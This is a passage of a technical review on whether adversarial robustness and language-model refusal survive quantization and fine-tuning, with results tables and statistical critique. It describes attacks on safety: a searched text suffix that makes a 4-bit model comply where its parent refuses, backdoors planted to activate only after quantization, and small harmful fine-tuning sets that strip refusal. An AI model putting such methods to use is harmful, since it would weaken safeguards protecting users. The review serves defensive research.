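where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, J measures how strongly each logit responds to each pixel, and p(β) gives the probabilities after multiplying the logits by β. Normally β is 1. With two classes and a lead of 20 for the correct logit, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the gradient almost vanishes. If β is 0.1, the lead shrinks to 2 and that probability rises to 0.12. Even after multiplication by β, the gradient is nearly six million times larger. The predicted class stays the same, because the order of the logits does not change.

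A much smaller β would shrink the gradient again, so Gupta and Ajanthan choose β separately for each network or image. A fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack on an adversarially trained full-precision network, leaving a robust accuracy of 61% instead of 49%.

The two studies quantized different parts of the network, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether binary weights alone cause masking. Gupta and Ajanthan used binary weights in every layer, whereas Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking on ImageNet either, where binary networks usually keep those two layers at full precision and add scaling factors.

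Weak attacks probably explain much of the disagreement in the literature about whether quantization helps or hurts robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, found that plain quantization had raised robustness in some experiments and lowered it in others. In *RobustMQ* (2023), quantized classifiers were nearly always more robust than their full-precision counterparts, with larger gains at fewer bits. But networks quantized with one method, LSQ, did better than those quantized with two rival methods under gradient attacks and worse under the stronger AutoAttack.

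### What adversarially trained classifiers keep

Ordinary classifiers have little robustness for quantization to remove, so the useful evidence comes from adversarially trained ones. All the robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Source and network | Method | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 4-bit rounding after training | 46.4% | 47.8% |
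| Li and colleagues, ResNet-20 | Retraining at 4 bits on clean images | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-20 | Retraining at 4 bits under attack | 46.4% | 48.5% |
| Lin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training with 2-bit activations | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Gupta and Ajanthan, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training with 1-bit weights | 47.2% | 42.1% |

The variant in the first row inherited its robustness, because nobody retrained it. Clean accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.2%. At 2 bits, the same method failed to produce a working network.

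Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as the number of bits decreases, but their figures for this method rise slightly, from 46.4% at full precision to 46.6% at 8 bits and 47.8% at 4 bits. The rise may not be real, because they measured it with a gradient attack and the quantized network's rounding of activations can mask gradients. Running AutoAttack, or testing the quantized network on adversarial examples built against the full-precision parent, would help to check this.

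The danger is much greater in the second row, where Li and colleagues trained the robust parent further on clean images while simulating the rounding, as quantization-aware training normally does. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero while clean accuracy rose to 89%. The same retraining at full precision also reduced robust accuracy to zero, so the loss came from training on clean images rather than from rounding. As in distillation on clean images, the higher clean accuracy was a warning sign.

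In the last three rows, the robustness comes at least partly from new adversarial training, which in Li and colleagues' setup needs seven additional passes through the network for each update. They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which the quantized network learns from a robust model without seeing adversarial examples. The 4-bit network reached 45.1% robust accuracy when it started from the robust parent's weights. With only 1% of the training images, it reached 43.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.4% to 66.9%.

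The binary networks in the last row lost about five points even with adversarial training, and six and eight points with two other training methods. Robust classification needs capacity, and a network with 1-bit weights has less of it. Evaluators can easily miss such losses. When Lin and colleagues replaced the activation function of their 2-bit network with a tanh curve, gradient masking inflated its measured robust accuracy to 71.0%. Adversarial examples from a separate network lowered it to 61.6%, below the 65.6% that the full-precision network scored on the same examples.

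Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested networks for microcontrollers, the small chips in appliances and sensors. They quantized adversarially trained networks to 16-bit and 8-bit integers after training, and concluded that a defence that works at full precision also works after quantization. The results for individual attacks are less tidy:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
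|---|---|---|---|
| Square attack, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | 66.0% | 72.0% | 79.0% |
| Square attack, ℓ<sub>2</sub> | 63.5% | 44.5% | 54.0% |
| Boundary attack | 18.5% | 17.5% | 79.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

Sixteen bits represent a small network very accurately, so rounding is unlikely to explain why accuracy under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> square attack fell by 19 points at that precision and by less at 8 bits. A better explanation is that the average perturbation was almost ten times as large on the 16-bit network as at full precision. The 8-bit network's 79.5% accuracy under the boundary attack is weak evidence of robustness, because GeoDA, which also sees only the network's decisions, fooled the same network on most images, though with larger perturbations. A fair comparison between precisions requires fixing the perturbation size and reporting the accuracy that remains after all the attacks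 combined.

### Language models at 8 and 4 bits

Rounding can change a model's borderline decisions about whether to refuse, but it has no small perturbation to erase, because a jailbreak can change the whole prompt. Agnihotri and colleagues compared a 16-bit Qwen3-4B with three quantized versions, using 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. One of the methods, AWQ, rescales the weights that receive the strongest signals so that rounding affects them less. The last column shows the result of a two-proportion significance test comparing the 16-bit parent with the plain 4-bit version.

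| Behaviour | Parent | 8-bit | AWQ | 4-bit | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% | 2.7 |
| Fulfils harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 1.4 |
| Handles ordinary user requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% | −2.1 |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% | −0.3 |

The increase in deceptive compliance at 4 bits is the clearest result, while the increase in harmful fulfilment could easily be due to chance. But the table contains twelve comparisons with the parent, so some will look large by chance. A standard correction would require a z of about 2.9, and even the deception result falls slightly short of that. The 4-bit model also handled ordinary requests less well, so the decline was not limited to safety. At 8 bits, all the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

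A second test by Agnihotri and colleagues gives better evidence that the model fulfilled harmful requests more often after quantization. They ran the parent and a 4-bit version on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts and scored the answers with a judge model trained for that benchmark. The parent fulfilled 35.9% of the requests and the 4-bit version fulfilled 44.1% (z = 2.4). The parent's rate was more than twice as high as in the first test, which used a different judge model, so only comparisons within one test are meaningful.

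The multiple-choice results would not have revealed the problem, because choosing between given answers does not test whether a model refuses when it has to write the answer itself. At 4 bits, the model's score on a test of truthfulness hardly changed, and its score for moral judgement fell by about as much as its scores for general and scientific knowledge.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised fulfilment of harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but most of this increase is probably not a loss of refusal. By Agnihotri's measure, which counts repeated three-word sequences, 42% of the 4-bit answers were incoherent, so at most 58% could be both coherent and harmful. At full precision, at least 53.6% were both. Coherent harmful answers therefore rose by at most about four points, and the judge must have counted many repetitive answers as harmful. The model had also lost much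 of its ability, since its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

Other results suggest that quantized models are safer. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, AWQ lowered the attack success rate by 15.9%. AWQ also gave Agnihotri's 4B model its lowest rate of fulfilling harmful requests, though that difference could be chance. In a study of models that write code, the quantized version was more robust in 51.59% of cases, too close to half to show a general advantage. That study also tested whether the models still did their task, not whether they refused harmful requests.

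AWQ does not reliably improve safety either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested it on two chat models while varying the way the models sampled their words, which can itself weaken refusal:

| Model | Parent | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.4% | 17.7% | 17.9% |

Attack success rose in both models. The similarity between the 8-bit and 4-bit results is puzzling, because rounding errors are typically about 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4 bits. Random sampling, or some other difference between the parent's setup and the variants', may have contributed. Given these results and those for Qwen, a developer cannot use the method and number of bits alone to predict whether attack success will rise or fall.

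### Methods that train while they quantize

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that fine-tune the model as part of quantization. AQLM fine-tunes the model after compressing its weights, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains a low-rank correction on top of a quantized model. Each method used ten harmless conversations as training data. Before quantization, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Llama-2 and 9.2% of the time against Gemma.

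| Method | Llama-2, 8-bit | Llama-2, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

The 8-bit and 4-bit models never differed in safety by more than 2.3 points. If rounding had caused most of the damage, the 8-bit models should have been much safer. The fine-tuning is the likelier cause, as it was when Li and colleagues retrained a robust image classifier on clean images.

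The training data mattered much more. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful requests with harmful answers instead, attack success on the 4-bit Llama-2 rose to 85.3% with QLoRA. A developer who uses one of these methods therefore needs to check the training data as carefully as for any other fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of AQLM and AWQ gives no reason to think that fine-tuning helps to preserve safety. They argue that it does because AQLM's 4-bit Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 18.5% and AWQ's had 42.4%, but they tested AWQ under harsher sampling settings, where the parent already scored 29.8%. Relative to the parent in each test, the rate rose by about 18 points for AQLM and 13 for AWQ.

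### Quantizing an adversarially trained language model

The models in these experiments had ordinary safety training. *MIXAT* (2025) more directly addresses whether adversarial robustness survives. Its method, MixAT, trains a model on persuasive rephrasings of harmful requests and adds small, optimized changes to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. CAT, an earlier method, uses only the numerical changes.

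An appendix compares Zephyr-7B models before and after 4-bit quantization. The researchers tested 40 harmful requests with several attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded on it. The appendix also gives MMLU scores.

| Training | Requests broken, unquantized | Requests broken, 4-bit | MMLU, unquantized | MMLU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.1% | 56.2% |
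| CAT | 90.0% | 87.5% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 56.3% |

The MixAT model kept most of its advantage after quantization. Its general knowledge score fell by less than two points, so a collapse in ability is unlikely to explain its resistance. It also did not become more cautious in general, since it answered 55% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests both before and after quantization, although that is a low rate.

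*MIXAT* concludes that quantization slightly improves robustness, but it tested too few requests to show this. The fall from 22.5% to 15.0% is three requests. Even if quantization had protected those three and exposed no others, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 25 points in the share of broken requests to a rise of about 10. For CAT, the difference is one request, and when the researchers repeated the attacks on a CAT model three times, the share of broken requests ranged from 40% to 70%.

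The appendix also compares training a model before quantization with training it in 4-bit form. For MixAT, attacks succeeded on 15.0% of requests with either approach. For CAT, they succeeded on 87.5% when the model was trained before quantization and 67.5% when it was trained in 4-bit form, but variation between attack runs could account for much of this difference.

MixAT does its adversarial training by learning a low-rank correction to the model's weights. When quantizing the model, a developer can keep that correction at higher precision or merge it into the weights and round everything together. The merged version needs its own robustness test because rounding also changes the correction that makes the model robust.

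### Weaknesses that appear only after quantization

A variant may be as robust as its parent on average and still have weaknesses that no test of the parent could find. Agnihotri and colleagues looked for such a weakness in Qwen3-4B by searching for a single piece of text that, added to any harmful request, would make the 4-bit model comply while its parent refused. They developed it on 24 requests and tested it on the other 426:

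| | Parent complies | 4-bit model complies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 35.9% | 44.1% | 8.2 points |
| Request with the added text | 32.6% | 46.2% | 13.6 points |

The effect is modest. Most of the wider gap comes from the parent refusing more often, and the 4-bit model's two-point increase could be due to chance. The gap is 35 points when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but that method counts answers that begin by agreeing and contain little harmful content. The experiment shows that an attacker can make the two models behave more differently, but the attack is not yet a strong jailbreak of the variant.

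The risk is greater when an attacker has prepared the weights. Many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same 4-bit model, so good behaviour before rounding does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier demonstration with two image classifiers, each containing a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger). One had an ordinary backdoor, which worked on 94.9% of triggered images at full precision. The other had a backdoor designed to activate only after quantization. Both classified about 83% of clean images correctly at full precision. At 8 bits, both backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and both remained effective at 4 bits.

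Researchers have found similar problems in language models. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work on safety flaws that stay dormant at full precision and emerge only at 4 bits. A company that downloads a model and quantizes it cannot rely on even thorough tests of the original file, because someone may have deliberately prepared the weights to hide such flaws. A company has little reason to fear this when it quantizes its own parent model.

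Quantization can also undo unlearning, which is training intended to remove from a model particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. Wee and colleagues cite a study in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that unlearning had supposedly removed. A likely reason is that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If the rounding step is 0.10 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.28 to 0.33, both values round to 0.30, so quantization erases the change.

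If red teamers find a jailbreak shortly before release and the developer fixes it with a small update, rounding may also erase part of that fix. The red teamers' jailbreak prompts are therefore worth rerunning on the quantized variant.

### Preserving safety during quantization

One way to protect safety is to include it in the quantization objective, which normally rewards only matching the parent's outputs on sample texts. Wee and colleagues developed Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) to do this. It uses two reference models: the chat model being quantized and the pretrained model it was made from.

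CAQ leaves the parent's weights W alone and learns a transformation T, which it applies before rounding:

$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

At full precision, T changes nothing, because its inverse cancels it. For example, a signal of 100 multiplied by a weight of 0.01 gives the same result as a signal of 10 multiplied by a weight of 0.1. But the rescaled numbers may lose less when the method rounds them. CAQ chooses T to minimise

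$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,q\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,q\big)$$

where p<sub>chat</sub> and p<sub>pre</sub> are the next-token probabilities of the chat model and the pretrained model, and q is those of the quantized model. The first term pulls the variant towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75. They calculate the first term only on the 500 tokens that the chat model considers likeliest, and the second on the 500 tokens where the two references differ most.

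The second term can push the variant further from the pretrained model than its parent is. If the chat model begins its answer to a request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the pretrained model does the reverse, an exact copy of the chat model would have a loss of −1.32. A variant that says "Sorry" 97% of the time would have a lower loss, −2.07, although it matches the chat model less well. CAQ can adjust only the transformation, which limits this effect, but a developer who uses it should check that the variant still answers harmless requests.

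Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding the weights alone. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a test that asks models to choose the safe answer, so higher scores are better:

| Model | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 50.3% | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| Chat, 16-bit | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| Chat, 4-bit with GPTQ | 36.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
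| Chat, 4-bit with OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| Chat, 4-bit with CAQ | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

The GPTQ models were too damaged for their safety scores to mean much. The Llama 3.1 version, for example, averaged 36% on general tasks, down from 68%. OSTQuant is the fairer baseline for CAQ, because CAQ builds on it and changes the loss. CAQ recovered about half of the safety score that OSTQuant had lost on Llama 3.1, almost three quarters on Llama 2 and a tenth on Qwen2. CAQ's average score on general tasks was 0.2 points higher than OSTQuant's on Llama 3.1, but 1.1 points lower on Llama 2 and 0.6 points lower on Qwen2.

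CAQ is easy to add to an existing process. It needs only 128 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text and took 26 minutes for Llama 2, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. But it also needs the pretrained model, which a developer may not have if the supplier released only the chat version. The samples contain no harmful requests, so any effect on refusal is indirect. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so CAQ's gains on it do not show that the variant resists jailbreaks better. Agnihotri's results show that such tests can miss changes in what a model writes.

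Q-resafe, a method from Chen and colleagues, repairs a model's safety after quantization. The developer uses the parent to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trains the quantized model on them with direct preference optimization. To preserve the model's general ability, Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety. Chen and colleagues report that it restores safety to about the parent's level, a larger recovery than CAQ achieved, though on different tests. Q-resafe trains on written answers to harmful requests, so it targets refusal more directly than CAQ does.

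Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe requires specially prepared data and additional training, and that it applies only to quantized weights, with some of them at higher precision. Keeping those weights at higher precision gives up part of quantization's speed and memory savings. The extra memory can be small if few weights need protection. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 raises the average from 4 bits to 4.12. Identifying the right 1% is difficult, because the weights that matter for refusing a plain request may not be the ones that matter under a jailbreak.

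The choice between these remedies depends on what quantization has damaged. If the variant has become incoherent, as Qwen3-1.7B did at 4 bits, the developer needs a better quantization method or more bits before any safety repair can help. If it is still capable but refuses less, CAQ is the option to try first because it takes fewer resources, and Q-resafe makes more sense when a test with written answers shows a clear loss. After Q-resafe, the variant's safety comes partly from new training, so the developer has to attack the repaired model rather than rely on results for the parent or the unrepaired quantized version.

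## Fine-tuning a robust model

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour. It can teach an image classifier new classes or a chat model to write database queries, but it can also remove robustness. For image classifiers, developers can often limit the loss by keeping the parent's features fixed or by fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For language models, even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the measured damage ranges from a few percentage points to an almost total loss of refusal.

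### Frozen features and full retraining

The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of features, and the last layer turns those features into a score for each class. To adapt a robust classifier to a new task, a developer can freeze the earlier layers and train only a new last layer, a method called linear probing, or retrain every layer on the new images.

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods using adversarially trained parents. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings.

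| Parent's training images | New task | New last layer only | Every layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

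With the CIFAR-100 parent, freezing the features preserved far more robustness than retraining every layer. Retraining every layer for CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the robustness, much as clean-image training did in distillation and quantization. With the ImageNet parent, the frozen features did worse on two of the three tasks, probably because CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are about 30 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size makes them blurry and unlike anything the parent trained on.

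Nern and colleagues explain the frozen-feature results with a bound. Let g(x) be the features of image x and W the weights of the last layer. The adversarial sensitivity score S measures how far an attacker can move the features on average:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ, the average damage from an attack then satisfies

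$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(Wg(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)-\ell\big(Wg(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]\ \le\ 2\,w_{\max}\,S$$

where w<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest row of W. If the features hardly move, the loss cannot rise much.

The bound requires a linear last layer and a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, which for cross-entropy is 2. To extend the result from the tested images to all images from the same source, the loss must also have an upper limit B, and the images must be independent draws that played no part in training. With probability 1 − ρ, the bound then holds with an extra term of

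$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

which for 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05 is about 0.014B.

In practice the bound is loose. When the CIFAR-100 parent was transferred to CIFAR-10, w<sub>max</sub> was 4.4 and S was 0.98, so the attack could raise the loss by at most 8.6, but the actual increase was 0.74. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

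The score S is more useful as a forecast, because a developer can compute it from unlabelled images before training. For the CIFAR-100 parent, S was 1.0 on the parent's own images and between 1.0 and 2.1 on the new tasks. For the ImageNet parent, S was 1.3 on ImageNet, 2.8 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and the frozen features lost most of their robustness on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The forecast does not cover full retraining, which changes the features. On CIFAR-10, retraining raised the CIFAR-100 parent's score from 0.98 to 8.93.

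The bound also suggests keeping the last layer's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, w<sub>max</sub> fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the damage from the attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

A second theorem applies to single images. The classifier's answer y cannot change if no permitted perturbation moves the features further than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

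where f(x)<sub>j</sub> is the score of class j and W<sub>j</sub> is its row of weights. Only 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 images met this condition, although 42.2% withstood the attack. Nern and colleagues used an attack to estimate how far the features could move, so even the 13.4% is not a certified figure.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also found that models' vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability after linear probing. Testing the parent can therefore help a developer choose among candidate parents, but it cannot replace a test on the new task, as the 0% on Fashion-MNIST shows.

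### Robustness rises, then falls

Most studies attack a model only after fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, attacked 231 models repeatedly during fine-tuning, at first every 50 steps. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it in seven ways on five datasets. Their attack took 15 gradient steps with a small budget of 1/255.

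On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in about 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the new, randomly initialised parameters learning to use the parent's features. Later, the model gains its last few points of accuracy from patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can alter.

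This experiment shows that robustness can decline while clean accuracy is still improving, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy may pick one of the least robust. Because the parent had no adversarial training, the experiment does not show how quickly inherited robustness disappears.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by plotting the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each method reached during training, then measuring the area under the curve. BitFit changes only the bias terms, the constants a network adds to its weighted sums. Compacter inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different parts of the image.

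| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| New last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple tasks and changes around the attention layers for harder ones. But BitFit looks like the safer default, because it leads by a large margin on the two simpler datasets, while Compacter leads by only 0.01 on each of the three harder ones. BitFit's advantage depends on stopping training at the right moment, since its robustness peaks higher than other methods' but also declines faster.

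Fine-tuning affected robustness to natural distribution shift differently. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested it on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy, then levelled off and declined only slightly at the end. Full fine-tuning did best here, peaking at 73% on average, compared with 61% for training only a new last layer. A developer who tests a fine-tuned classifier only on unusual but natural images could therefore miss a large loss of adversarial robustness.

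### Attacking the model during fine-tuning

If a developer needs both a retrained network and robustness, the usual remedy is adversarial training on the new task. A robust parent still helps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, adversarially fine-tuned the same network from three starting points, using a budget of 8/255. These are its robust accuracies under a ten-step attack:

| Starting point | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
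|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 31.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary ImageNet parent | 39.9% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| Adversarially trained ImageNet parent | 48.4% | 26.6% | 19.8% |

Starting from a robust parent added six to nine points over starting from an ordinary one, which is the best evidence here that a benefit was inherited rather than relearned during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary parent delays learning of the new task and can leave accuracy close to chance. Its remedy is to vary the attack budget on a schedule during training.

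TWINS is a fine-tuning method designed to preserve more of the robust parent. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each signal and divide by a standard deviation. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the parent's means and standard deviations with those of the new images. TWINS trains two networks that share all their weights except those in the batch-normalisation layers. The first uses the parent's means and standard deviations, and the second uses those of the new images. Each network receives half of every batch of attacked images, so the method adds almost nothing to training time. The developer keeps only the second network after training, so the method also adds almost nothing to the variant's size.

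TWINS improved on plain adversarial fine-tuning by an average of 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack over five datasets. Robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on Caltech-256 and the bird dataset. TWINS also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training lost 2.4 points between its best checkpoint and its last, while TWINS lost 0.8.

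Two ordinary choices, the weight decay and the parent model, mattered at least as much. Plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reached between 44.7% and 48.5% robust accuracy depending on the weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. On CIFAR-100, switching to a parent trained with a budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255 raised its robust accuracy from 23.5% to 27.7%, more than TWINS achieved with the weaker parent. Both changes are therefore worth trying before adding a new method.

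Liu and colleagues also tested two more direct ways to preserve the parent's robustness. One penalised differences between the variant's features and the parent's, and the other mixed the parent's training images into the new data. Neither improved robustness on CIFAR-10, and both reduced it on Caltech-256. Liu and colleagues suspect that such strong constraints stop the network from learning the new task.

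### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

Developers who add a skill to a language model usually want it to keep refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, could remove its safety behaviour, as Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) recount in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*.

Recent measurements of how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals vary widely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly every harmful request. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate (ASR) reached as much as 85.7%. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and the model then gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of harmful requests.

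Several differences could explain the gap. The 85.7% is the highest result across several models and datasets. Guo, Chen and colleagues safety-trained some of their models themselves, and may have done so less thoroughly than Llama-2's developers did. Tan and colleagues used LoRA, which Guo, Chen and colleagues found to reduce the early damage. The two teams also tested with different harmful requests, so a developer cannot use either figure to predict the result for another model.

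A small share of harmful data has a clearer effect. Adding 5% to Alpaca raised Llama-2's harmful answers from 3.1% to 40.4%. With 10% harmful data, Tan and colleagues measured:

| Model | Main fine-tuning data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 21.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Film-review labels | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 60.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 67.1% |

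Tan and colleagues attribute the low figure for mathematics to the data being less risky than conversational data. That does not explain why film-review labels, which are not conversational either, did the most damage. The labels are very short, so the harmful examples may have made up most of the text the model learned to write.

These models are too similar in size to show whether larger ones lose less. Shang and colleagues found that their models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lost more refusal than the one with 1.7 billion, but the larger models came from a different family.

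All these models had ordinary safety training rather than adversarial training. The tests mostly used plain harmful requests, so the results concern refusal, and resistance to jailbreaks could fall by more or less than refusal did. The image results give some reason for concern, since retraining on clean data removed almost all the robustness of some adversarially trained classifiers. A developer could test this in chat models by fine-tuning an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one on the same task data, then developing new jailbreaks against each.

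### Why refusal is easy to lose

One explanation for the fragility is that safety training is "shallow", meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Guo, Ma and colleagues attribute this finding to later work by Qi's team. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 95% of harmful requests and, when it starts to help instead, stops only 5% of the time. Overall, it refuses about 95% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning on helpful answers lowers the first figure to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, the model refuses only about 34%. Consistent with this explanation, Guo, Chen and colleagues found that adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved ASR without changing the weights.

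Another explanation is that safety training changes the weights only slightly, so a small later change can undo it. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with random noise instead of fine-tuning. Noise in the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its ASR on HarmBench from 10.7% to 16.7%, and noise in its activations raised it to 25.7%. But the noise also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the increases may not come from a weakness specific to safety.

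A third possibility is that learning the task and keeping refusal require opposite changes to the same weights. Earlier researchers found that harmless examples with this conflict were especially damaging. Guo, Chen and colleagues compared the examples with the most conflict, those with the least and a random selection, and found that all three sets did similar damage. Conflict can therefore contribute to the loss of refusal but is not necessary for it.

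Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of a target answer responds to changes in the weights:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_ig_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a harmful request, y<sub>i</sub> is a refusal, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the model's probability of giving that refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose 11-fold in part of the last layer but fell in the middle layers. The same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

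This is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because the gradient of a log probability is small when the probability is high. For a single choice between refusing and complying, lowering the probability of refusal from 99% to 50% makes the gradient 50 times larger and its square 2,500 times larger. The lost refusals may therefore have caused some of the rise in sensitivity, but that would not explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers.

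They also read out which words each layer favoured. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but support for compliance words grew earlier and ended higher. This is better evidence that fine-tuning had not erased what the model had learned about what to refuse. In another test, they copied internal signals from one model into the other and found that the last layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused or complied. But the model computes its next word directly from the last layer's signals, so copying them would change the choice no matter which layer the damage started in.

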